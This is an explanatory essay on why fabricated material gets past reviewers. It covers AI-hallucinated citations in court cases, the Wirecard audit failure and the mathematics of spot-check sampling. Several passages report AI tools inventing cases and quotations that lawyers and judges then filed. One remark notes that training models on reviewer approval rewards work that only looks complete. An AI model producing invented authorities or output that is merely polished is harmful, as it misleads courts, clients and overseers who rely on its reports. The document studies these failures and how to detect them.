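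Under a California judicial standard in effect since September 2025, judges should verify any AI material they or their staff use. Eight days after its opinion in *Torres Campos*, the Court of Appeal added a note that the standard does not appear to cover lawyers' draft orders, and that checking the citations in those orders is equally important.

### Readers who left the check to someone else

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), an insurance case in a federal court in California, two law firms shared the work for one side. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who added the research to the brief. They did not know he had used AI and did not ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

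Each firm could have assumed that the other had checked the cases. The outline came from a fellow lawyer, and lawyers normally expect a colleague who sends them research to have read the cases in it. The lawyer who wrote the outline could expect the people finishing the brief to check it before filing.

Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, caught the errors. The court had appointed him as special master to settle disputes over which documents the insurer could withhold. He wrote that the authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, so he looked them up to learn more. One long quotation strongly supported the argument, but it did not appear in the real decision it was attributed to. In this case, a convincing fabrication made him more likely to check the source because he wanted to use it. A false citation on a minor point would have given him less reason to look.

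Wilner emailed the lawyers about two authorities he could not confirm. Later that day K&L Gates sent a new version of the brief without those two, and an associate thanked him for catching them. About half a dozen other errors remained. Two unverifiable authorities in one short brief were a good reason to check all the others, but the lawyers had treated his question as a report of two slips. Wilner learned of the AI use only after he ordered a fuller explanation. He struck the briefs, ordered the firms to pay $31,100, and wrote that he had come close to putting the false material into an order of his own. The insurer's lawyers had no chance to warn him because both sides filed their briefs at the same time.

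The opponents did have that chance in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). Amir Mostafavi, the plaintiff's lawyer, drafted his appeal briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI systems to check for errors. He filed the enhanced versions without reading them. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so a search by name would have found them. One passage about repeated motions for summary judgment (a request to decide a case without a trial) supposedly came from *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real decision that never mentions summary judgment.

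The defendants' lawyers answered Mostafavi's arguments on the merits. The court concluded that they seemed to have learned of the fabrications only when it ordered Mostafavi to explain them. They may not have needed to open the cases he cited, because a 2005 California Supreme Court decision settled the main question, whether the trial judge could consider a second motion for summary judgment, in their favour. A lawyer who is trying to win and has a decisive precedent gains little from reading the other side's weaker ones.

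Lawyers in *Landberg v. City of New York* gave much the same explanation when appeal judges asked why they had not reported false citations in another party's brief. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, the city's lawyer said she had read all the briefs but did not focus on the citations "because it was not our issue". The neighbouring property owner's lawyer said he had not noticed that the principle of law was wrong. That principle concerned the standard by which the appeal court should decide the case. The presiding judge was astonished that neither lawyer had raised the error.

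Policies and extra reviewers have not reliably prevented such errors. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent New York law firm, had an AI policy, training and a second review, but none of these prevented the errors its opponent found in a filing in April 2026. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his own firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. The firm had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned of the problem, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm. He almost certainly knew that AI invents quotations, so more training would probably not have helped. He needed to read the decisions, which takes much longer than removing quotation marks.

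### When the warning comes and the judge does not act

A successful source check doesn't help if the decision-maker ignores the result. In *H. C. v. Contreras* (California Court of Appeal, 2026), a mother had asked for a protective order for her young son, alleging that his father had hit him. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005) for the meaning of "disturbing the peace". No such decision exists, although a 2004 case with the same name deals with a change in custody. The mother's lawyer promptly told the trial court that the citation was false.

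The trial judge cited it anyway and refused the protective order. The relevant part of the ruling matched the father's brief almost word for word, with "Mother" in place of the mother's name. It also left out the same space after a section symbol, which suggested to the California Court of Appeal that the judge had copied and pasted the text.

The copied passage also misstated a statute, which probably mattered more than the invented case. California's Family Code lists four kinds of abuse, any one of which can justify a protective order. The mother alleged one of them, causing or attempting to cause bodily injury. The brief, and then the ruling, treated a reasonable fear of immediate injury as a requirement. Looking up *Enrique M.* would not have exposed this error, because the code section was real and the passage only misstated what it says. The mother's lawyer had also pointed out that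 mistake.

Of the three steps to a catch, the lawyer had completed two, selecting the items and exposing them, but the judge did not act. The appeal court did not establish why. The judge may have skipped the mother's reply, or read it and failed to connect it with the passage when drafting the ruling. The appeal court reversed the decision and sent the case to a different judge about 17 months after the trial court announced its ruling in December 2024.

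False material can also start in a judge's own office. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. The judges later explained that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research and a law clerk in Wingate's had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with a draft. In each case the draft had gone onto the public docket before the usual review, so the lawyers who received it were in effect the first people to check it.

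### What the tally of caught cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the most widely used list of such cases. He told Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, that he started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for the courts. By 23 November 2026 the list held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries. Eleven months earlier the total was 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

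Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It does not try to track every fake citation that people file. Like other tallies of caught cases, it therefore can't be used to calculate a miss rate. The list has 2,334 cases, and it would look the same if courts had overlooked another 584 like them (a miss rate of 20%) or another 21,000 (90%). It also omits errors that lawyers corrected quietly before a judge wrote about them.

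Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the American entries with the about 40 million cases filed in the United States since the start of 2023 and finds one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher. Many lawsuits also end without a brief that cites precedents, so the rate among briefs that cite them must be higher still. Charlotin doubts that the problem is major. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He is probably right that most filings contain no invented cases.

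The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. Part of the latest drop will disappear as he adds older decisions. His list grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 entries date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were earlier rulings.

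Some of the decline may also come from a change in the kind of error. In February, a federal appeal court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Searching for the case will not expose these errors, because the case is real. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that even a quick skim may not, because the case may concern the right area of law. If fabrications are shifting from invented cases to invented holdings, courts would catch fewer of them even if lawyers filed just as many.

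The list is more informative about who gets caught. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries as of 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885, and lawyers were involved in 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and had already reached 361 in 2026. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) examined 114 cases involving American lawyers and found that the great majority of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms. Such lawyers are less likely to have a colleague to check their work or a subscription to a good database. Bonar, for example, had no paid subscription when she defended *Twigg*. But large firms may also be better at settling an embarrassing error before a judge writes about it, so the figures do not establish that small firms make more errors per brief.

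It is also not always clear whether AI was responsible. Vaquill found that Charlotin had recorded the tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. In *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, errors that looked AI-generated turned out to be human. Lawyers misquoted and miscited cases long before language models existed, and the legal news site Above the Law has published the argument that courts almost never punished them for it until AI made the problem notorious. Some of the increase since 2023 may therefore come from judges looking harder and writing about mistakes they would once have ignored. But closer scrutiny cannot explain wholly invented decisions with invented judges and quotations, which a careless person would have little reason to produce.

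### Should lawyers have to check an opponent's citations?

Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist, observed on LawNext that before generative AI, a lawyer could fairly safely assume that a case cited by an opponent existed. The remaining risk was that the case did not support the point it was cited for. Ambrogi thought *Noland* might be the first decision to address whether lawyers now have to look for fabrications by the other side. The court fined Mostafavi $10,000 but declined to make him pay the defendants' legal fees, partly because their lawyers had not alerted it to the false quotations. The lawyers had also not documented the fees they were claiming.

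Other judges have since been more direct. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge discovered nonexistent cases only after the hearing, when she looked up the key cases to read them. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases cited against his client. The judge did not punish him, but wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". Federal judges in Texas and Mississippi have also said they expect lawyers to report fictitious citations, because otherwise an error may go unnoticed and affect the outcome.

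April Dawson, a law professor who follows these rulings, sees the check as part of a lawyer's existing duty to the client. She told the ABA Journal, in *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, that lawyers who carefully read the cases their opponents rely on will notice when one does not exist. There is good evidence that they can. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyer found that six cases in the borrower's opening brief were invented. The borrower's side called them citation or formatting errors and then cited more fake cases, bringing the total to 23. The lawyer in *H. C. v. Contreras* also caught invented cases, but the judge disregarded her client's reply.

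The law professor Eugene Volokh at first thought that lawyers should not have to check every citation in an opponent's brief. He wrote on the Volokh Conspiracy that lawyers will naturally read cases critical to the other side's argument, but that many citations support side issues or undisputed points. Westlaw has a tool that checks a whole brief at once, but someone still has to work out whether each warning points to a fabrication or a typo and write up the result, and the client pays for that time. Volokh now advises lawyers to run the tool on opponents' briefs anyway, mostly because judges have made their annoyance clear. He doubts that judges will sanction lawyers who don't.

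Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, objects to sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. The federal rule on court filings applies to the person who signs them, and he told ABA Journal that punishing other lawyers would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". But he accepts that many judges no longer think it is enough to check only the citations that look odd.

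Wilkinson's distinction seems right for sanctions. The person who files a citation can verify it with the least effort, and has to read the case anyway to use it honestly. If the opponent must check everything too, the innocent client pays for the other side's carelessness. *Torres Campos* is a harder case than it first appears, since Torres lost his argument on appeal partly because his lawyer had failed to object to Bonar's invented cases. But that lawyer had also put them into a document of her own and asked a court to sign it, so even a duty to verify only one's own filings would have covered her.

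If opponents were expected to read the cases an argument depends on and run a quick search for the rest, they would have much less work and would catch most wholly invented cases. They would miss many false quotations and false holdings on minor points, which neither side has much reason to read closely. This approach also requires an opponent with a lawyer and a database. When two people represent themselves, the judge and court staff may be the only readers able to look a case up, and some courts now ask parties for copies of the decisions they cite.

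## Why do audits miss forged evidence?

Auditors routinely ask outsiders to confirm what a document claims, which most peer reviewers and many lawyers don't do. This should make an invented bank balance harder to pass off than an invented court case. But an audit is weakest when the people who made up the figures also influence the source the auditor consults. The German payments company Wirecard reported false balances for years, and an outside trustee confirmed them in writing to its auditor.

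### What an auditor promises

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning one important enough to matter to the people who rely on them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing standards used in much of the world. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that do them.

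IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international standard on fraud, requires auditors to provide reasonable assurance, not certainty. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, its American counterpart, states that even a properly performed audit may miss a material fraud, because the auditor may unknowingly rely on false evidence that appears valid. Neither board defines reasonable assurance as a probability, so there is no agreed miss rate at which an audit firm has failed to provide it.

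Auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error. The IAASB considers the risk greatest when managers commit the fraud, because they can alter records and override the controls that would stop other employees. Some commenters on a draft of the new standard wanted it to state that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), the board disagreed because an auditor who must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material fraud has to try to detect it. The board also added a reminder that the limits of an audit do not excuse an auditor who settles for unpersuasive evidence.

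### How auditors gather evidence

PCAOB's *AS 1105* describes seven ways to obtain evidence. Auditors inspect documents and assets, watch staff carry out processes, question people, get written confirmation from third parties, redo calculations, repeat the company's own procedures, and compare figures with expectations based on related data. Comparing figures with expectations is close to a reading check, and so is redoing a calculation using only the company's numbers. A fabricator who keeps the figures consistent will pass both. Confirmation is a source check. Inspection may be either, depending on who supplied the document. A bank statement sent directly by the bank is independent evidence, but the company's finance department could have altered a copy it hands over.

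Under PCAOB standards, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else, and originals are more reliable than copies. Collecting more weak evidence does not make up for its poor quality, so ten internal memos that agree on a bank balance are no substitute for a reply from the bank.

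Neither the PCAOB nor the IAASB expects auditors to authenticate documents. The PCAOB notes that audits rarely involve authentication and that auditors are not trained as experts in it. Testing every invoice and signature for forgery would also make an ordinary audit extremely expensive, and most documents are genuine. Under the international standard, an auditor who has reason to believe that a document is not authentic must investigate, but does not have to run procedures designed to find such reasons. The IAASB's examples of warning signs include duplicated serial numbers, an unexpected logo, a change of font, and an electronic file edited after its supposed completion date. A skilled forger avoids leaving such signs, so nothing in the document prompts the auditor to investigate.

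The older version of ISA 240 stated that auditors "may accept records and documents as genuine" unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The IAASB deleted this sentence in the 2025 revision. Accounting firms and professional bodies objected that the deletion might seem to widen auditors' duty to check authenticity. Regulators supported the deletion and wanted the board to remove the same idea from ISA 200, the standard on an auditor's overall objectives. The board left that question to another project, so the idea remains in ISA 200 for now. The board also declined to require a "suspicious mindset", because it wanted to keep ordinary audits distinct from forensic ones, which investigate suspected wrongdoing.

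The deletion will probably change attitudes more than procedures, because the board kept the rule that auditors need not search for forgeries. The revised standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, which for most companies means the 2027 accounts.

The PCAOB has added a more specific requirement for electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor, such as a bank statement. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company modified it or the controls that are supposed to prevent this. The requirement applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). It addresses tampering by the company, but does not help if the outsider's original document is false.

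### Wirecard's false balances

Wirecard said that partner companies in Asia processed payments for it in countries where it had no licence, and that a trustee held large sums from this business in escrow accounts. The company collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of this cash and half of its stated revenue did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022).

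Singapore prosecutors have described how Wirecard's auditor, EY, came to accept one set of balances. According to Singapore Law Watch's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard*, EY asked the trustee, Citadelle Corporate Services, on 23 February 2016 to confirm all the accounts it held for Wirecard at the end of 2015. In March, Citadelle's director, Shanmugaratnam, received draft wording for the reply from Jan Marsalek, a senior Wirecard executive. Shanmugaratnam put the wording into three letters on Citadelle's letterhead and emailed them to EY on 29 March. Each letter confirmed an escrow account containing between €30 million and a little over €66 million, although Citadelle held none of the money. EY acknowledged the email the same day.

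EY selected the right items and wrote to an outside party, Citadelle, which replied to it directly. By the PCAOB's definition, the letters were confirmations, and they nominally counted as more reliable evidence than anything Wirecard could have supplied itself. But Wirecard had written Citadelle's reply, so it was no more independent than a statement from Marsalek would have been, even though Citadelle was a separate company.

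An expert in forged documents would not have helped with these letters either. The IAASB treats a document as authentic if its stated source produced it and had the authority to do so, and if nobody has improperly altered it. Citadelle's director did write the letters, on the company's own letterhead. They were authentic, but their contents were false, so the only way to expose them was to ask someone who could check whether the money was there.

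A Singapore court convicted Shanmugaratnam in September 2025 over 13 letters from March 2016 to April 2018, which stated that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion in Wirecard funds, according to Singapore Police Force's *Two individuals convicted and sentenced for falsification of accounts* (2026). The arrangement had nearly failed early on. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) describes how Citadelle had to send Wirecard a second email, this time confirming that it held the €150 million Wirecard had reported. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, has told judges in Munich that in later years he forged bank statements and balance confirmations himself and sent them to Citadelle, which forwarded them to EY.

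Statements from the banks themselves discredited the balances. Wirecard had said that the escrow money was at OCBC Bank in Singapore until 2019, when it moved to the Philippines. OCBC said that neither Wirecard nor its Singapore trustee had ever had an escrow account there, Fortune (2020) reported. KPMG, which Wirecard had hired for a special audit, could not confirm that the Philippine deposits had ever existed. The Philippine banks then disowned the account statements that EY had seen. On 18 June 2020, according to BTW Media, Wirecard announced that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion and that there were signs of spurious confirmations. Four days later the company conceded that the money probably did not exist.

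KPMG received forged documents too. Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging papers in early 2020 related to a €50 million payment, which the company shared with both firms. KPMG still reported that it could not confirm the balances. Its task was to investigate whether they were real, so it could report that it had failed to find the money. An annual auditor has to reach an opinion on the whole company, usually by a deadline, and a plausible letter from a trustee lets the auditor move on to other checks.

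### Could EY have caught it?

EY argues that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, and auditing standards give this defence some support. The PCAOB warns that a third party colluding with management may send a false confirmation, and that an auditor who has done the work properly may believe it.

Martin Wambach, an auditor whom the German parliament appointed as special investigator, was much more critical. His team examined 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including working papers and 40,000 emails. He concluded that EY had missed signs of fraud risk in its audits for 2014 to 2016 and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. For 2018, he found that the data EY used were not detailed enough to check the Asian partners' individual transactions. EY seems to have verified revenue from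 those partners only indirectly, through balance confirmations from them and the trustee, the parties whose existence and honesty were in question. A person familiar with the report, quoted by Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard*, added that the documents EY relied on came from Wirecard rather than from neutral parties such as banks.

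The investigator's criticism is stronger than EY's defence on the central point, although EY was certainly deceived. The trustee could only vouch for accounts at a bank, and the bank was the better source. OCBC might have refused to discuss a trustee's account with an auditor, but EY would then have known that it had no independent evidence for a very large sum. Although collusion made Citadelle's letters convincing, it does not explain why EY relied on them for so long without an answer from the bank.

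EY had other reasons to look harder. BNN Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard audits faulted by German parliament investigator* reports that EY's audit for 2016 raised about 20 issues, some with a substantial effect on the accounts, and that EY signed off on the accounts anyway. The California judge similarly cited an invented case despite receiving a warning about it.

A Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they materially overstated the company's assets, but it did not need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forgeries. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the judges in the criminal trial called former chief executive Markus Braun's claim to be a victim baseless. The verdict on him and two co-defendants is due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

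### How frauds come to light

Forged documents are common in corporate fraud, though the sums are usually far smaller than Wirecard's. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. The perpetrators created false physical documents in 39% of cases and false electronic documents in 28%. They tried to conceal the fraud in all but 11% of cases.

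Tips first exposed 43% of these frauds. Internal audits, done by the organisation's own staff, found 15%, management reviews found 13%, and external audits found at most 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees and about a third from customers and vendors. These people often know facts that are not in the accounts, for example that a supplier does not exist or that goods never arrived.

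A detection rate for external auditors would require the number of frauds they had a chance to find. The figures, like the tally of fake citations in court, cover only cases that came to light, so they cannot show that auditors miss 97% of frauds. Suppose auditors found three of 100 known frauds. They caught half of those they had a chance to find if they examined the accounts in only six cases while the fraud was under way, but 3% if they did so in all 100. Undiscovered frauds would lower either figure.

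Most of the cases also fall outside what external auditors mainly look for. Theft or misuse of an organisation's assets occurred in 90% of all the cases, with a median loss of $100,000, which would be immaterial in the accounts of a large company. Financial statement fraud, the category closest to the Wirecard case, occurred in 6%, with a median loss of $1 million. The median loss from frauds uncovered by external audits was more than twice that from frauds uncovered by tips.

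In the survey, the typical financial statement fraud lasted 24 months before anyone detected it, so a company with yearly audits would normally have had at least one during the fraud.

### What inspectors find in audit files

The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits each year and publishes the results. Its main measure is the share with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that inspectors think the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest American firms:

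| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Audits of brokerage firms do much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

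A deficiency in an audit does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports deficiencies in three of 64 audits. In one, Deloitte did not test any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer goods company used to record some of its revenue, and it used too small a sample elsewhere. The prices may all have been right. None of these deficiencies led to a finding that Deloitte's opinion was incorrect.

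The rates don't describe all audits either. Inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits because they considered them risky, and only 12 at random. They reviewed only part of each audit. All three deficient audits came from the risky group. The PCAOB therefore warns against treating its selection as representative or comparing its results across firms and years.

EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, is sceptical. It calculates that the Big Four's overall rate had a one in 14,000 chance of falling from 20% to 8% by luck, and that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The government has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff, and the four firms'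 reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier they all had the same date. The post concedes that its explanation is speculative because the inspection process is confidential. The low odds make chance an unlikely explanation, but the fall could still reflect better audits, more lenient inspections or a different choice of audits to inspect.

Even a strict inspection would be poor at finding forged evidence. Inspectors have only the auditor's records and the company's public disclosures, with no direct access to the company's managers or books. They can see that a confirmation is missing or that the auditor tested too few invoices. But if a file contains a signed letter from a trustee and the amount matches the accounts, they have little reason to doubt the letter. Citadelle's letters of March 2016 would have made a file look more complete.

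### Who writes the file, and for whom?

Before an audit firm signs its opinion, senior staff review the work of junior staff, mostly by reading working papers, the records of what the team tested and concluded. Rich, Solomon and Trotman (1997) described this review as a form of persuasion. The preparer wants the reviewer to accept the papers, knows something about what she looks for, and shapes them to satisfy her.

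A junior auditor who knows that the manager always asks about unpaid invoices will probably test them more carefully, which can improve the audit. But he can also write up a weak test more confidently than it deserves, or leave out a conversation that raised doubts. Either way, the manager sees a complete record with a clear conclusion. She may know that juniors do this and read more sceptically, but to find out what he left out, she would have to examine the underlying evidence or question the people who supplied it. Training AI models on reviewers' approval similarly rewards work that looks complete.

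The person who prepares an audit file can mislead reviewers without intending to. An EY junior who filed Citadelle's letters and noted that the balances matched would have described the evidence accurately. A manager would then have relied on the junior's honest account of a false letter, and a partner on the manager's approval. Each further review would have added confidence without anyone checking that the money existed. More experienced reviewers are better placed to ask why a trustee was answering for a bank, but they have to read the file with that question in mind.

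In 2025 Deloitte gave the Australian government a consultancy report that contained invented references. Auditing standards don't cover consultancy work, so the report is not evidence that Deloitte's auditors accept forged documents. It resembles the conference papers with invented references more than the Wirecard case, because no outsider vouched for the false sources and a reader could have found the problem by looking them up.

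## What can a spot check or a second reader prove?

In a spot check, a reviewer examines a sample of items and draws a conclusion about the rest. This can show that fabrication is not widespread, but it can seldom rule out a single invented item. A second reader helps less than one might expect, because readers tend to miss the same things. Simple probability shows how strict these limits are, and a result from computer science shows what a document would need to avoid them.

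### How many checks does a catch take?

Suppose a share p of a large set of citations is false. A reviewer picks n of them at random and looks each one up without ever making a mistake. Each pick is true with probability 1 − p, so all n are true with probability (1 − p)^n. Otherwise she catches at least one false citation:

P(catch) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the citations are false, 100 checks give her a 63% chance of a catch, and she needs 299 to reach 95%.

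Real checks sometimes fail. Let d be the chance that checking a false item exposes it and leads the reviewer to report it. Each pick then produces a catch with probability pd:

P(catch) = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

The table gives the number of checks she needs for a 95% chance of at least one catch.

| Base rate (p) | Perfect checks (d = 1) | Weak checks (d = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 |
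| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,985 |

The number of checks needed is roughly 3/(pd), so it doubles if each check is half as reliable. A d of 0.3 is close to the share of planted errors that BMJ reviewers reported. It should be much higher for looking up a citation and much lower for reading a well-made fake.

Veterinary scientists plan disease surveys in this way, and they first measure d, which here is the share of infections the test detects. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes a plan to test 106 herds, enough for a 95% chance of detecting the disease if 3.5% of herds have it and the blood test detects 80% of infections. An early field study in Bulgaria had found that the test detected only 59%. At that rate, the survey would have needed 144 herds. Planted-error studies provide the equivalent figure for human reviewers.

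PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, notes that the size of the whole set has almost no effect on the number of checks needed unless the set is very small. A single paper's reference list is small enough for its size to matter. If a list has 50 references, two of them invented, and a reviewer looks up five, the probability that she misses both is (45 × 44)/(50 × 49), or 81%. Her chance of catching at least one is therefore 19%, or 6% if d is 0.3. To raise it to 95%, even with perfect checks, she would have to look up 39 of the 50.

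The formulas also assume that each pick is independent of the others, but fabrications cluster. One author invents 12 of 14 references and the next invents none. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items from each cluster and ρ measures how alike items in the same cluster are. If a reviewer checks 30 references from each of ten papers and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 3.9, and she learns about as much from her 300 checks as she would from 77 independent ones. She would learn more by checking one reference in each of 300 papers.

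### What does a clean sample show?

A reviewer who finds no faults in n checks can still calculate an upper limit for the base rate, p. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n when n is more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of operations. If 60 checks find no faults, and the checks never miss one, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 5%.

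The PCAOB uses the same numbers as an example. If an auditor will tolerate a control failing in up to 5% of cases and finds no failures in a sample of 60, she may conclude that the risk that the true rate is above 5% is acceptably low.

If each check catches a fabrication with probability d, the limit becomes 3/(nd). When d is 0.3, a clean sample of 60 shows only that the base rate is below about 17%. The PCAOB recognises that an auditor could examine every item and still miss a misstatement in the documents, but the formula in its appendix for planning samples assumes that this risk is negligible. That assumption is reasonable for a missing approval signature, which anyone can see, but much less so for a forged letter.

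The rule also leaves out what the reviewer knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should include this knowledge in the calculation, since a cautious-looking upper limit can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose a set of documents contains either no fabrications or 1%, and a reviewer makes 299 perfect checks and finds nothing. If she first thought the two equally likely, the chance that the set contains fabrications falls to about 5%. If she had good reason to put that chance at 90%, it falls only to 31%. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) also distinguish the chance of detecting a disease from the chance that a herd is free of it, in a review of methods for showing that cattle are free from infection. They add that certainty would require a perfect test of every animal.

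Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the rule of three to work out when someone can stop checking an AI model's drafts. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and an error that escapes wastes ten hours. Checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and it takes 352 clean drafts in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. Lijo also had an AI reviewer check drafts against company filings. When its instructions gave a tenth of the drafting model's true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate.

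### When one false item carries the conclusion

A random spot check estimates how often a report's claims are false, but readers often depend on one particular claim. Suppose a report makes 200 claims and one is false. Most people would accept that 0.5% error rate, and a random check of 20 claims has only a 10% chance of including the false one. If the report's recommendation depends on that claim, the recommendation is unsupported even though the other 199 claims are true.

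Long arguments are especially vulnerable to false claims. If a conclusion needs k claims to be true and each is false with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same as the first formula. With 20 necessary claims and a base rate of 1%, the argument has an 18% chance of containing a false step. Finding no errors in a sample of 60 doesn't rule out a base rate of 5%, which would raise that chance to 64%.

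Auditors deal with this by examining all of the most important items instead of sampling them. The PCAOB's example is an item so large that a misstatement in it could by itself exceed what the auditor will tolerate. The special master in *Lacey v. State Farm* did something similar when he looked up the authorities that had persuaded him.

Sampling is better suited to finding faults that recur. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors select pieces of work at AI companies and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on that piece would pause until the team could explain it. The authors expect a sample to reveal systematic failures of understanding at modest cost. That is plausible if many teams have stopped reading their models'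 code, but a sample could easily miss one very important change that the team understands badly.

### Which items should a reviewer choose?

The PCAOB lets auditors examine every item, pick specific items, or take a sample. Checking every item makes sense when there are few items or software can do the work. Otherwise the auditor can check only some items, and the best way to choose them depends on what the fabricator did.

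Suppose a ledger lists 1,000 payments worth €10 million in total. One payment went to a supplier that does not exist. The auditor has time to check only 30 payments but makes no errors on those.

- **Random selection** gives every payment the same chance, so she finds the false one 3% of the time, whatever its size.
- **Value-weighted selection** gives every euro the same chance. If the false payment is €1 million, each draw has a 10% chance of landing on it, and 30 draws find it 96% of the time. If it is €1,000, they find it 0.3% of the time.
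- **Risk-based selection** follows signs of trouble. If 50 payments went to new suppliers and the false one is among them, checking 30 of those finds it 60% of the time. If the fraudster used the name of an old supplier, she never finds it.

An auditor can project the results of a random or value-weighted sample onto the whole ledger. Under PCAOB standards, she cannot do this with items she picked because they looked risky. For example, if she checks only new suppliers and finds nothing wrong, she has learned little about the old ones.

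A reviewer who relies on suspicion alone can miss a lot, as Carlisle found when *Anaesthesia* began to request patient data routinely. Plausible fabrications by definition have few warning signs, so an auditor who selects items by risk also needs a random sample. The auditor can do both by dividing the items into groups by risk, checking more of the risky ones, and choosing at random within each group.

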